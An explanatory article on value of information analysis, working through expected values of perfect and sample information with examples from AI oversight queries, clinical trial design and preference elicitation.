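# Value of information analysis for deciding what human feedback to request

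## What is the value of a question, and how is it calculated?

Value of information analysis is a method in decision theory for calculating the value of a piece of information before anyone has obtained it. That value is the amount by which the information would improve, on average, a decision that has yet to be made. Health economists use the method to decide whether a clinical trial is worth its cost, and engineers use it to plan inspections of structures. It also applies to AI systems that act for people, because these systems are often unsure what people want or whether they would accept what the system is about to do. A system can ask them, but human attention is scarce, and a system that asks about everything doesn't save anyone work.

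A request to a person for a judgement, comparison, correction or approval that will guide what an AI system does or learns is an oversight query. Value of information analysis treats such a query as a purchase. The price is the person's time, and the system gets a better decision in return, or sometimes the same decision it would have made anyway. To work out whether the purchase is worthwhile, the system needs five things:

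1. The decisions open to it, including doing nothing.
2. A utility for each decision in each possible state of the world, meaning a number for how good the result would be.
3. A prior, the probabilities it gives to those states before it hears an answer. The probabilities it holds afterwards are the posterior.
4. An answer model, the probability of each answer given the true state. Statisticians call this the likelihood.
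5. The cost of asking, in the same units as the utility.

The answer model is the part people most easily forget. Without it, the system can't calculate how much a "no" should change its estimates, because a "no" from a careful expert is stronger evidence than one from somebody rushing through a queue.

### A worked example

An assistant is deciding whether to delete a folder of old files. Deleting it is worth +10 if the user wants it gone and -40 if the user does not. Leaving it alone is worth 0 either way. The assistant's prior probability that the user wants it gone is 0.85.

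Suppose first that the assistant cannot ask. Deleting the folder has an expected utility of 0.85 × 10 + 0.15 × (-40) = 2.5, which is higher than the 0 from leaving it alone, so the assistant deletes it. If the probability of gaining 10 were below the break-even point of 0.8, deleting would have a negative expected utility and the assistant should leave the folder alone.

Now suppose it could learn for certain, before acting, whether the user wants the deletion. In the 85% of cases where the user does, it would go ahead and collect 10. In the other 15% it would hold back and collect 0. The average is 8.5, which is 6.0 more than the 2.5 it expects without asking. That 6.0 is the expected value of perfect information (EVPI), the most that any answer about the user's wishes could be worth here. Counting only the mistakes gives the same figure, because perfect knowledge prevents a loss of 40 in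 15% of cases, and 0.15 × 40 = 6.

Real reviewers make mistakes. If a reviewer is right 90% of the time, whichever answer is correct, the assistant calculates how likely it is to hear each answer, updates its prior by Bayes' rule for each one, and finds the best decision in each case. It then averages the expected values of those decisions, weighted by the probability of each answer.

| Reviewer's answer | Probability of hearing it | Posterior that the user wants the deletion | Expected utility of deleting | Best decision |
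|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.78 | 0.981 | 9.04 | Delete |
| No | 0.22 | 0.386 | -20.68 | Leave alone |

The probability of a "yes" is 0.85 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.1 = 0.78, and the posterior probability after a "yes" is 0.765 / 0.78 ≈ 0.98. The assistant's expected value is 0.78 × 9.04 + 0.22 × 0 = 7.05 with the reviewer's answer and 2.5 without it. The difference, 4.55, is the expected value of sample information (EVSI), and the question is worth asking if it costs less than that.

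The 4.55 is the average gain from stopping unwanted deletions minus the average loss from stopping wanted ones. The reviewer stops an unwanted deletion in 13.5% of cases, which saves 40 each time, or 5.4 on average over all cases. The reviewer stops a wanted deletion in 8.5% of cases, which loses 10 each time, or 0.85 on average.

### The general definitions

Write $a$ for a decision, $\theta$ for the unknown state of the world, $U(a,\theta)$ for the utility and $y$ for the answer. Then

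$$\text{EVPI} = \mathbb{E}_\theta\left[\max_a U(a,\theta)\right] - \max_a \mathbb{E}_\theta\left[U(a,\theta)\right]$$

$$\text{EVSI} = \mathbb{E}_y\left[\max_a \mathbb{E}\left[U(a,\theta)\mid y\right]\right] - \max_a \mathbb{E}_\theta\left[U(a,\theta)\right]$$

Both formulas subtract the value of the best decision on present knowledge. In both, the first term has the maximum inside the average, because the decision-maker chooses after learning something. The tutorial *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* (Jackson, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) sets out the formulas in this form for public health models, with "net benefit" in place of utility.

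*Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (Iskandar, 2026) points out that these formulas use the prior twice, to rank the decisions and to weight the average over what the decision-maker might learn. The analysis therefore assumes that the decision-maker has a single prior they are willing to endorse.

Often the state has several unknown parts and a question bears on only one of them. The expected value of partial perfect information (EVPPI) is the gain from learning one part, $\phi$, exactly, while the rest stays uncertain:

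$$\text{EVPPI}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_\phi\left[\max_a \mathbb{E}\left[U(a,\theta)\mid \phi\right]\right] - \max_a \mathbb{E}_\theta\left[U(a,\theta)\right]$$

Suppose the loss of 40 in the folder example is an average. An unwanted deletion costs 10 if a backup exists and 70 if it does not, the two cases are equally likely, and whether a backup exists is independent of what the user wants. If the assistant learns that there is a backup, deleting is worth 8.5 - 1.5 = 7. If it learns that there is none, deleting is worth 8.5 - 10.5 = -2, so it leaves the folder alone. Knowing about the backup therefore gives it 3.5 on average, and the EVPPI of the backup is 3.5 - 2.5 = 1.0. The EVPPI of the user's wishes is still 6.0. The values of separate questions do not generally add up. Here, learning both answers is worth 6.0, not 7.0, because an assistant that knows what the user wants does not need to know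 whether there is a backup.

The last definition, the expected net benefit of sampling (ENBS), is the EVSI summed over everyone the decision affects, minus the cost of collecting the answers. Jackson and colleagues multiply the benefit per person by the number of people, present and future, whom the decision will affect, and they warn that this number is uncertain. In oversight, suppose a reviewer's time costs 20 and an answer is worth 4.55 for a single folder. The assistant should not ask about one folder, but if the same answer would settle five identical cases, it is worth 22.75 and the assistant should ask. This holds only if the same unknown fact governs all five cases, since five users with separate wishes would each need a separate question.

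EVPI is much easier to compute than EVSI because it needs no answer model, and it is a useful first screen. *A Pragmatic Bayesian Adaptive Trial Design Based on the Value of Information* applies this screen to studies that can stop early. If perfect information would not be worth the cost of continuing, imperfect data would not be either, and there is no need to calculate EVSI.

The decision can also be a choice of which number to report. If the penalty is the squared error, the best report is the mean of the reporter's probability distribution, and the expected penalty is the variance of that distribution. EVPI is then the variance, and EVSI is the amount by which the data are expected to reduce it. Jackson, Presanis and colleagues (2017), in *Value of Information*, used this version to find which surveys would most reduce uncertainty about HIV prevalence among men who have sex with men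 in London.

Subtracting a cost from a utility gain works when utility increases linearly with money or time. Otherwise, the increase in expected utility and the highest price the decision-maker would pay are different measures of the information's value. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* gives numerical examples with an exponential utility function, a standard way to model risk aversion. The two measures rank sources of information the same way within a single decision problem, but they can disagree across different problems, which a system has to compare when it shares one reviewer among many unrelated decisions.

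These formulas all give a myopic, or one-step, estimate of a question's value, because they assume the system must decide immediately after receiving the answer. Nonmyopic planning values a question together with the later questions it may lead to, so a first question that wouldn't change the decision by itself can still be worth asking if it makes a second one useful.

### Where the method comes from

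Jackson and colleagues credit Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer's *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961) with the first detailed account of these quantities. Ronald Howard's *Information Value Theory* (1966) considered a company bidding for a contract while unsure of its own costs and of the lowest rival bid. Howard imagined a clairvoyant who could reveal the rival bid, and calculated the most the company should pay to hear it. The same reasoning applies to a fallible expert once the company has a model of how the expert's estimates relate to the truth.

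The underlying idea is older. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces it through Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) to a 1931 article by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson and two unpublished pages by the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey, who died in 1930. Hosiasson and Ramsey both asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less.

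### When an answer is worth nothing

Information has value only through the decisions it changes. Jackson and colleagues illustrate this with a policy to cut air pollution, which a government will adopt if it expects the policy to prevent more than 500 strokes. Suppose the current estimate is below 500, so the government plans to do nothing. If the true figure is 300, learning it gains nothing, since the plan stays the same. If it is 600, learning it gains 100 prevented strokes beyond the break-even point. The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is the average of these gains over all possible true figures, and many of the gains are zero.

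If the assistant in the folder example asks a reviewer who is right 55% of the time instead of the careful one, a "yes" raises its probability from 0.85 to 0.874 and a "no" lowers it to 0.823. Both answers carry some information, but both leave the probability above the break-even point of 0.8, so the assistant deletes the folder either way and the EVSI is zero. A reviewer here has to be right more than about 58.6% of the time before a "no" can change the decision. Above that, each extra percentage point of accuracy adds 0.145 to the value of asking, up to the EVPI of 6.0 for a perfect reviewer.

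The prior matters as much as the reviewer does. These are the values for the same payoffs and the same 90% reviewer, with different priors:

| Prior that the user wants the deletion | Decision without asking | EVPI | EVSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | Leave alone | 2.0 | 0 |
| 0.50 | Leave alone | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| 0.80 | Either | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| 0.85 | Delete | 6.0 | 4.55 |
| 0.95 | Delete | 2.0 | 0.85 |
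| 0.99 | Delete | 0.4 | 0 |

At a prior of 0.99, a "no" from a reviewer who is usually right still leaves the assistant 92% sure that the user wants the deletion. It would go ahead whatever the reviewer said, so asking has no value. People may not be comfortable with a system that reasons this way, but the arithmetic is correct for the numbers it starts from. The value of asking peaks at a prior of 0.8, where deleting and not deleting have equal expected value.

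### Why free information cannot hurt on average

EVSI has been zero or above in every case so far, and it is a theorem that EVSI is never negative. The best-known proof is in I. J. Good's 1967 note *On the Principle of Total Evidence*.

Let $p$ stand for the decision-maker's probabilities, and let $V(p) = \max_a \sum_\theta p(\theta)\,U(a,\theta)$ be the value of the best decision at $p$. For any one decision, the expected utility is a linear function of $p$. $V$ is the maximum of several linear functions, and such a function is always convex, meaning that a straight line drawn between two points on its graph never passes below the graph. The proof needs one more fact. Under Bayes' rule, the posteriors weighted by the probability of each answer average out to the prior. So, by the standard inequality for convex functions (Jensen's),

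$$\sum_y P(y)\,V(p_y) \;\ge\; V\Big(\sum_y P(y)\,p_y\Big) = V(p)$$

where $p_y$ is the posterior after answer $y$. The left side is the value of deciding after the answer and the right side is the value of deciding now. The difference between them is the EVSI.

In the folder example, $V$ is zero up to a probability of 0.8 and then rises as $50p - 40$. The two posteriors, 0.386 and 0.981, lie on either side of this bend. At the prior of 0.85, a straight line joining their points on the graph has a height of 7.05, while the graph itself is at 2.5. Skyrms uses this kind of diagram in *The Value of Knowledge*, showing the gain from an experiment as the vertical gap between a line and a curve. If both posteriors fall on the same straight section of the graph, the gap is zero, as it was for the 55% reviewer. Torsell states that the gain is positive unless the same decisions are best after every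 possible answer.

The theorem is about averages, so a particular answer can still do harm. The assistant loses 10 if a "no" is mistaken. Even a true answer can mislead. *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry* (Pettigrew, 2024) gives the example of someone who thinks sun, wind and rain are equally likely. Staying in is worth 8. Going out is worth 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain, for an average of 7, so this person stays in. If they are told correctly that it is not raining, the average for going out rises to 10, so they go out. If it is windy, they get 6 instead of the 8 they would have got by staying in.

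The proof also leans on several assumptions, and for a system that puts questions to people some of them are easy to break.

- The answer is free. If it has a price, subtract the price from the EVSI, and the result can be negative.

- Asking changes nothing except what the system believes. The same decisions stay open and they lead to the same results. Skyrms recalls an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello makes sure that a match is dry by lighting it. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, describes a reader who looks up the villain of a crime novel while deciding whether to read it, and so spoils the book. An assistant that asks whether the user would enjoy a surprise party has made the same mistake.

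- The system will update by Bayes' rule, will then take the best decision, and knows both things about itself. Skyrms mentions a compulsive loser who learns correctly from the evidence and then picks the worst act. Such a person has good reason to avoid evidence.

- Exactly one of the possible pieces of evidence is true in each state of the world. A fallible reviewer can satisfy this, because what the system learns is "the reviewer said no", and that is true even when the reviewer is wrong.

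- The system ranks decisions by expected utility, with probabilities that do not depend on which decision it takes. Pettigrew shows that people who are averse to risk, or to unknown odds, can reasonably pay to avoid free information. The theorem also fails for evidential decision theory, which judges an act partly by what choosing it would reveal about the world.

An example from Pettigrew shows why the fourth assumption is subtler than it looks. A handkerchief is rose, teal or ochre, each with probability one third. Its owner answers "rose or teal" if it is rose or teal, and "teal or ochre" if it is ochre. A bet pays 3 if the handkerchief is teal and loses 2 otherwise. Before asking, the bet is worth -1/3, so a sensible person declines it. Someone who takes the answer at face value will think teal 50% likely whichever answer they get, and so will always accept the bet and lose 1/3 on average.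 Asking therefore leaves them worse off, even though every answer is true.

An answer model fixes this problem. The owner says "teal or ochre" only when the handkerchief is ochre, so a listener who knows how the owner answers will decline the bet after hearing that. After "rose or teal", the bet is worth 1/2. The owner gives that answer two thirds of the time, so asking is now worth 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3. The listener has to update on the fact that this person gave this answer, rather than on its literal content.

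Schwarz doubts that any real case satisfies the fourth assumption exactly. Someone who learns a fact also learns that they know it, and this second piece of knowledge can matter, as it does to the reader of the crime novel. For most practical questions, the effect is probably too small to worry about.

The proof calculates averages using the system's own prior and answer model, so the system will compute a value of zero or more for every free question even when those probabilities are badly wrong. The probabilities have to be right for the answers to help on average in the real world. For example, suppose an assistant obeys a reviewer that it models as 90% accurate but who is actually tossing a coin. The assistant earns 1.25 per folder, when it would have earned 2.5 by never asking.

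## How do designers of medical trials use it to choose a sample size?

Suppose a health service is considering a new treatment. The evidence so far favours it, but comes from a few hundred patients and may be misleading. The service can adopt the treatment now, or pay for another trial and decide afterwards. If it wants a trial, someone has to choose how many patients to recruit.

Health economists first put health and money on one scale. In Britain, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service on what to fund, uses a price for a quality-adjusted life year, meaning a year in full health or its equivalent. *Value-adaptive clinical trial designs for efficient delivery of publicly funded trials* (Flight, Brennan and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual price as £20,000 to £30,000. A treatment's net benefit is the health it produces, valued at that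 price, minus what it costs. The incremental net benefit is the new treatment's net benefit minus the old one's. Its true value is unknown, but the service should switch to the new treatment if it is above zero and keep the old one if it is below.

### The normal case

*The value of information and optimal clinical trial design* (Willan and Pinto, 2005) shows how to find the sample size that maximises the value of a trial's results minus its cost. The calculation is simplest when all the uncertainty follows a normal distribution.

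Let $\theta$ be the true incremental net benefit per patient. The prior for $\theta$ is normal, with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$. Each observation is a pair of patients, one on each treatment, and the difference between their net benefits varies around $\theta$ with standard deviation $\sigma$. The average of $n$ pairs, $\bar{x}$, then varies around $\theta$ with variance $\sigma^2/n$. By Bayes' rule, the posterior mean $M$ is a weighted average of the prior mean and the trial's result:

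$$M = m + w(\bar{x} - m), \qquad w = \frac{s^2}{s^2 + \sigma^2/n}$$

Before the trial nobody knows $\bar{x}$, but the prior implies a distribution for it. That distribution is normal with mean $m$ and variance $s^2 + \sigma^2/n$, the uncertainty about $\theta$ plus the sampling noise. So $M$ is also normal with mean $m$, and its standard deviation is

$$v = w\sqrt{s^2 + \sigma^2/n} = \frac{s^2}{\sqrt{s^2 + \sigma^2/n}}$$

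This $v$ measures how far the trial is likely to move the estimate. It is close to zero for a tiny trial and rises towards $s$ as the trial grows. *Efficient Monte Carlo Estimation of the Expected Value of Sample Information* (2016) explains that more data can pull the final estimate further from the prior mean. Before the trial starts, the final estimate is therefore more variable for a larger trial, even though a larger trial leaves less uncertainty at the end.

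After the trial the service adopts the treatment if $M$ is positive and gains $M$ per patient. Otherwise it keeps the old treatment and gains 0. On average it gains $\mathbb{E}[\max(M,0)] = m\,\Phi(m/v) + v\,\phi(m/v)$, where $\phi$ is the standard normal density and $\Phi$ is the cumulative probability. Without the trial it would gain $\max(m,0)$. Subtracting one from the other gives the EVSI per patient:

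$$\text{EVSI} = v\,\phi\!\left(\frac{|m|}{v}\right) - |m|\,\Phi\!\left(-\frac{|m|}{v}\right)$$

Putting $s$ in place of $v$ gives the EVPI.

Take $m$ = £500, $s$ = £1,000 and $\sigma$ = £8,000. The service thinks there is about a 69% probability that the new treatment is better, and would adopt it if it had to choose today. Suppose the decision will affect 10,000 future patients and each pair in the trial costs £2,000.

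| Pairs in the trial | $v$ | EVSI per patient | EVSI for 10,000 patients | Cost of the trial | Expected net benefit of sampling (ENBS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | £781 | £123 | £1.23m | £0.2m | £1.03m |
| 200 | £870 | £153 | £1.53m | £0.4m | £1.13m |
| 400 | £928 | £173 | £1.73m | £0.8m | £0.93m |
| Perfect information | £1,000 | £198 | £1.98m | | |

Of these three sizes, 200 is the best. Going from 200 pairs to 400 costs another £400,000 but adds only about £200,000 of value. The exact optimum is about 186 pairs, where the ENBS is still £1.13 million to the nearest £10,000, so a designer who picks a slightly different size loses almost nothing. Very small trials are worth little, about £3 per future patient for five pairs and about £15 for ten, because a handful of results will hardly ever overturn a £500 lead.

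The best sample size depends heavily on the number of future patients. With 100,000, the best trial has about 700 pairs, but with 1,000, no trial of any size is worth running. Perfect information would still be worth £198,000 in the smaller case, enough to pay for 99 pairs, but the imperfect information from a real trial is worth less than the trial costs.

Willan (2014), in *Bayesian Decision Theory and the Design and Analysis of Randomized Clinical Trials*, concludes that a new treatment for a rare disease needs less evidence before a health service adopts it, because fewer people stand to gain from more certainty. The population also depends on whom the funder is acting for. A provincial government that counts only its own residents will find that the best sample size is zero more often than a national government considering the same trial.

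### Sample sizes set by statistical power

Most trial designers base the sample size on the smallest difference between treatments that would matter to doctors, rather than on the value of information. They recruit enough patients that the trial's chance of detecting a difference of that size, called its power, is typically 80%, while the chance of a false alarm stays at 5%.

In the example, a trial with 80% power to detect a difference of £1,000 needs about 500 pairs, and one designed to detect £500 needs about 2,000. The trial with 2,000 pairs would cost £4 million, about twice what perfect information would be worth to the 10,000 patients. Both sample sizes would be the same whether 1,000 or 100,000 patients stood to benefit.

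Willan mainly objects that every trial uses the same error rates, however serious an error would be. One trial compared two wavelengths of laser for an eye disease. If the two work equally well and doctors wrongly prefer one, patients only see a different colour of light. Another trial compared planned caesarean sections with vaginal births for breech babies, where wrongly concluding that caesareans are better would lead many women to have unnecessary surgery. Willan adds that researchers often work backwards, starting from the number of patients they can afford and solving for the "smallest important difference" that justifies it.

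Bader, Cossin and colleagues (2018) point out in *A new approach for sample size calculation in cost-effectiveness studies* that a significance test doesn't help a health service choose between treatments when the result isn't statistically significant, though the service must still choose one. They argue that it should choose the treatment with the higher expected net benefit, whether or not the difference is significant.

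The two methods sometimes give similar sample sizes. For a French study of telemedicine for nursing-home patients with chronic wounds, Bader and colleagues calculated a sample of 328 from the value of information and 306 from power. For three other French trials, the value-based and power-based sizes per group were 1,233 and 1,000 in the first, 75 and 75 in the second, and 12,951 and 17,350 in the third.

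Earlier cost-effectiveness data seldom exist for a new intervention, so Bader and colleagues replace the prior with an assumed true effect. Their calculation covers the risk that an unlucky sample leads to the wrong conclusion, but not the risk that the assumed effect is wrong, which is much of what a prior is meant to account for. The power calculations start from the same assumed effects, which probably explains some of the agreement between the two methods.

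A clear advantage of power calculations is that a 5% false-alarm rate holds whatever anyone believed beforehand, so a sceptic can accept it without accepting the designer's prior. Flight and colleagues suggest a compromise in which designers choose the trial by its value, then simulate it to report its power and bias.

### Recalculating as the data arrive

A trial with a fixed sample size commits the funder to the full cost at the start. Many trials instead have interim analyses, at which researchers look at the results so far and may stop. *A Pragmatic Bayesian Adaptive Trial Design Based on the Value of Information* describes a value-driven adaptive design that uses ENBS to decide when to stop. At each interim analysis, the researchers update their probabilities and calculate the ENBS of recruiting one more batch of patients. If it is positive, they continue. Otherwise, they stop and recommend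 the treatment with the higher expected net benefit.

The ENBS here accounts for the benefit lost by waiting for results. While the trial runs, people outside it keep receiving the treatment already in use, which may be the worse one.

The case study compares two ways to protect babies in Australia from respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), a common cause of serious lung infections. The current treatment is to give the baby protective antibodies, which costs 590 Australian dollars. The alternative is to vaccinate the mother, which costs 330. The study values an avoided medical visit at 5,200 dollars, so vaccination is the better choice unless it leaves the baby's risk of needing a visit more than 5 percentage points higher than the antibodies would. The trial can recruit up to 2,000 mother-and-baby pairs and costs a million dollars to set up plus 2,000 dollars per pair.

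Before any data arrive, the ENBS of the first stage is about 121 million dollars, so the trial should start. What happens next depends on the truth, which the researchers set in two simulated scenarios:

- If vaccination leaves the risk 8 points higher, the antibodies are the better choice. In one simulated trial the ENBS fell from 101 million dollars at the first interim analysis to 6 million at the second and 0.02 million at the third, and recruitment ran to the maximum.
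- If vaccination leaves the risk only 2 points higher, vaccination is the better choice. In one simulated trial the ENBS was already about -77 million dollars at the first interim analysis, so recruitment stopped there.

In both scenarios, the true difference is 3 points from the break-even, which comes to 156 dollars per birth, or about 47 million a year for Australia's 300,000 births. Waiting is more expensive when vaccination is better, because every extra year of research keeps the whole country on the worse option. When the antibodies are better, the country is already using them, so another year adds only the cost of the research. Over 10,000 simulated trials of each kind, the average sample was 1,205 pairs when vaccination was better and 1,538 when the antibodies were. The final choice was correct in 97.0% and 93.5% of trials respectively.

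Designers using this rule look ahead only to the next interim analysis. Looking ahead one more analysis took about three days of computing instead of five seconds, and it led to the same decisions in the simulated trials.

Flight and colleagues describe a design that accounts for every possible decision through the end of the trial. Before the trial begins, its designers calculate a stopping boundary by dynamic programming, which starts from the last possible decision and works backwards. *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials* (2026) notes that this reduces the problem to a table when a few summary statistics capture all the relevant information in the data. During the trial, the researchers compare the current estimate of incremental net benefit with the boundary and stop recruiting if the estimate crosses it. They then wait for the outcomes of patients already treated before making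 a recommendation. If each patient's follow-up takes longer than the whole recruitment period, recruitment ends before any results appear, so a fixed sample size does just as well.

Designers can also use the boundary to decide whether to run a trial at all. If the prior mean is far enough from zero, the service should choose a treatment immediately. If it is somewhat closer, a fixed trial is best, and a sequential trial is best only when it is closer still.

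Researchers have applied this design retrospectively to three British trials by simulating thousands of trials from the real data. ProFHER compared surgery with a sling for fractures of the upper arm near the shoulder. Big CACTUS tested computer-based speech therapy after a stroke. HERO tested the drug hydroxychloroquine against a placebo for arthritis of the hand.

| Trial | Pairs in the original design | Pairs in the best fixed design | Average pairs in the sequential design | Gain in expected net benefit, sequential over original |
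|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProFHER | 125 | 112 | 73 | 0.27% |
| Big CACTUS | 95 | 435 | 166 | 6.7% |
| HERO | 124 | 177 | 174 | 0.19% |

The evidence in ProFHER soon favoured the sling, so the sequential design would have stopped early and cut the research cost from £1.47 million to £1.25 million. In HERO the treatments looked about equally good value throughout, and there was rarely a reason to stop early. Big CACTUS had too small a sample given how uncertain the decision still was, and the larger sample adds nearly £7 million of expected benefit. The gains in the other two trials are about £0.1 million each.

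It is unsurprising that the value-based designs did better, as Flight and colleagues acknowledge, because the original designers were not trying to maximise net benefit. The size of the gain is more informative than its direction, and in two of the three cases it was tiny. Choosing the sample size well seems to matter mainly when the conventional method gives a size far from the best one.

### Delay and imperfect uptake

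The simple formula assumes that results arrive at once and that every doctor then follows them. Relaxing these assumptions can change the answer completely, as Willan shows with the Canadian trial CADET-Hp. The trial tested adding antibiotics to the standard treatment in 288 patients with persistent indigestion. Treatment succeeded for 51% of the patients who took antibiotics and 37% of the others, and the antibiotics also lowered average costs. If a success is worth 250 Canadian dollars, the incremental net benefit is about 87 dollars per patient, and there is a 12% chance that the antibiotics are the worse choice. Willan asks whether Canada should run a second trial before adopting them, given 80,000 new patients a year and a horizon of 20 years.

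| Assumptions | Best number of patients per group | Expected net gain (Canadian dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| Every patient joins the trial and results are immediate | 463 | 1.3 million |
| 1% of patients join, and follow-up and analysis take 15 months | 0 | No trial is worthwhile |
| The same delay, and doctors adopt the antibiotics only as the evidence gets stronger | 486 | 64.3 million |

A trial is not worth running once delay is counted, because patients outside it go without the antibiotics while it runs and lose an expected 87 dollars each. Those losses total 8.7 million dollars over the 15 months of follow-up and analysis alone. Perfect information would be worth only about 6.6 million dollars across all 1.6 million patients, so no trial could make up the loss.

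In the last row, the trial is worth running again because the assumption about what happens without it has changed. Willan assumes that no doctor prescribes the antibiotics while the probability that they are cost-effective is below 75%, that all doctors do once it reaches 99%, and that uptake rises in between. On the existing evidence, only 31% of patients would get them. Waiting therefore costs much less, and a second trial would raise the expected share to about 70%. Most of the 64.3 million dollars comes from persuading doctors of something the analyst already thinks is probably true. If there is a cheaper way to persuade them, most of the case for the trial disappears.

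*Calculating Expected Value of Sample Information Adjusting for Imperfect Implementation* (Heath, 2021) extends the adjustment to models that do not follow a normal distribution. In Heath's example, a new treatment is better by 5,600 dollars per patient on average, but it has only a 57% chance of being the better choice and doctors aren't using it. The example assumes they will start using it when that chance passes 60%. Recording side effects in 60 patients is then worth about 6,100 dollars per future patient, while a randomised trial of 400 patients to measure how well the treatment works is worth about 1,800. Heath warns that assuming full and immediate uptake can make a study look either better or worse than it is. However, the adjusted figure depends on a guess about how doctors respond to evidence, and they may care more about safety or the main clinical result than about cost-effectiveness.

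The same reasoning can set the length of a trial that is already running. *Calculating the Expected Net Benefit of Sampling for Survival Data* (Vervaart, 2024) examines pembrolizumab combined with axitinib for advanced kidney cancer. When NICE appraised the combination, only 18% of the patients in the main trial had died, so estimates of long-term survival were mostly extrapolation. Between 2011 and 2022, 69% of NICE's appraisals of new cancer drugs used trials in which fewer than half of the patients had died.

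In Vervaart's model, the best option is to approve the drugs at once and review the decision after another 18 months of follow-up, rather than the 31 planned for the trial. Longer follow-up would give better data, but fewer patients would be left to benefit from it. The result assumes that NICE can withdraw its approval. If withdrawal takes six months longer than expected, the best option is to withhold approval until the data arrive. Vervaart cites experience in the Netherlands, Belgium and Germany showing that health systems find it hard to stop paying for a drug once they have started.

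### How far funders use the method

Funders mostly use value of information analysis to supplement conventional sample-size calculations. British health economists increasingly report the value of further research for fixed trials, but *A Pragmatic Bayesian Adaptive Trial Design Based on the Value of Information* finds that this analysis seldom replaces the conventional calculation. It is rare in adaptive trials. The three British case studies all analysed finished trials, and Flight and colleagues still list prospective use as future work.

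Flight and colleagues' account draws on workshops in 2019 with staff from Britain's main public funder of health research and from the units that run its trials. Participants thought that most of the necessary systems already existed. Their largely practical concerns were that interim analyses cost money, that researchers need a prior they can defend, and that doctors used to fixed trials may distrust a result from one that stopped early. Flight and colleagues propose running the value-based calculation alongside a conventional trial, without letting it affect the trial, to see how it would have performed.

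### How an oversight query differs from a trial

A medical trial informs a specific decision. Some oversight queries do too, such as a request to approve deleting a folder. But when a person compares two answers to help train a model, the comparison will affect what the model does in situations nobody has listed, so it is hard to say which decision the comparison improves.

The size of the affected population is often just as unclear. An approval may settle one action, while a judgement used in training may affect millions of conversations. In the normal example, increasing the population from 1,000 patients to 100,000 changed the best choice from no trial to a trial with 700 pairs. A designer who is unsure by the same factor of 100 how many cases an answer will affect therefore can't say whether the question is worth asking.

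There is also no agreed way to value the outcomes in money. The amount NICE will pay for a year of healthy life is public, so people can argue about it, but nobody publishes a figure for how much reviewer time is worth spending to prevent a leaked email. The system's designers have to invent one, and the number of questions the system asks will depend on it.

Oversight queries have some advantages over medical trials. Answers usually arrive in minutes rather than years, so the delay does much less harm. The system that requests the answer is normally the one that acts on it, so it can do so immediately, without having to persuade thousands of doctors. Similar queries may also recur thousands of times, which lets designers check whether the answers improve decisions as much as predicted.

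Medical trials have a large advantage over AI assistants because people examine the trial models more carefully. In the kidney cancer appraisal, a NICE committee reviewed the manufacturer's assumptions and preferred different ones on important points, including how long the drugs' benefit would last. An AI assistant deciding whether to interrupt someone relies on its own prior and answer model, and usually nobody reviews either before it acts.

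## How is it applied to questions about what a person wants?

When a system acts for a person, the uncertainty is often about how much the person values each outcome, whereas a health service planning a trial has usually settled that and is unsure which treatment works better. A travel assistant, for example, can look up the price and timing of every flight, but not how much its user would pay to avoid leaving at five in the morning. The unknown state $\theta$ in the formulas is then the person's utility function, and the data are the person's choices, ratings or corrections. Computer scientists use the term "preference elicitation" for requesting these data.

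### Treating a person's utilities as uncertain

In *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000) proposed treating a person's utilities as random quantities, with a prior estimated from the utilities of similar people. In their example, a pregnant woman can have one of two prenatal tests for abnormalities such as Down's syndrome, or neither. Both tests raise the risk of miscarriage, and the more accurate one raises it more. The best choice depends heavily on how she feels about a miscarriage and about having a child with Down's syndrome, but the usual advice was that every woman over 35 should have a test.

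The traditional way to measure such feelings is the standard gamble. The woman imagines choosing between a certain outcome and a gamble that gives the best possible outcome with probability $p$ and the worst one otherwise. If she is indifferent at $p = 0.7$, the certain outcome has a utility of 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. An interviewer normally varies $p$ until she is indifferent, and repeats this for each outcome. The prenatal model has 108 outcomes, so this would take far too long.

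Chajewska and colleagues' system instead asks one yes-or-no question at a time, about any outcome and any $p$. It repeats three steps:

1. Find the decision with the highest expected utility, given what it knows so far.
2. Estimate how much worse that decision is, on average, than the one that would be best for this particular woman. If the expected loss is below a set threshold, stop and recommend the decision.
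3. Otherwise, ask the question with the highest value of information and update on the answer.

The expected loss in step 2 is the same quantity as the expected value of perfect information (EVPI), so the system stops when even complete knowledge of the woman's wishes would add little.

To write the criterion in general form, let $P$ be the system's current probabilities over utility functions $u$, and let $P_r$ be its probabilities after answer $r$. The best recommendation now is worth

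$$EU^*(P) = \max_x \mathbb{E}_{u \sim P}[u(x)]$$

where $x$ ranges over the options. The posterior expected utility of a question $q$ is the average value of the best recommendation after the answer, and the question's value is the improvement over recommending something now:

$$PEU(q) = \sum_r \Pr(r \mid q)\,EU^*(P_r), \qquad \text{value of } q = PEU(q) - EU^*(P)$$

This is the expected value of sample information (EVSI) with a person's answer as the sample.

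The system could ask about any $p$ between 0 and 1, but it has to check only a few values. When the utilities of different outcomes are independent, the best $p$ is always a point where two decisions have equal expected utility, like the break-even probability of 0.8 in the folder example. A question with a different $p$ would separate the women who should choose one decision from those who should choose the other less well.

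Chajewska and colleagues tested the method on 51 utility functions collected from pregnant women for an earlier study. They estimated the prior from four fifths of the women and tested the system on the rest, once for each possible age of the mother. With the looser of two stopping thresholds, the system asked 2.3 to 3.9 questions on average, depending on age, and its recommendations lost 0.01 to 0.04 of utility. With the stricter threshold, it asked 5.9 to 9.0 questions and lost 0.001 to 0.015. It usually overestimated the loss, so it rarely stopped too early.

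These are few questions for a model with 108 outcomes. However, the system treats every answer as correct, even though many people answer standard gambles inconsistently. The questions it chose were at least fairly easy, because people make most of their mistakes when $p$ is close to their point of indifference, and the first question's $p$ was 0.41 away from it on average.

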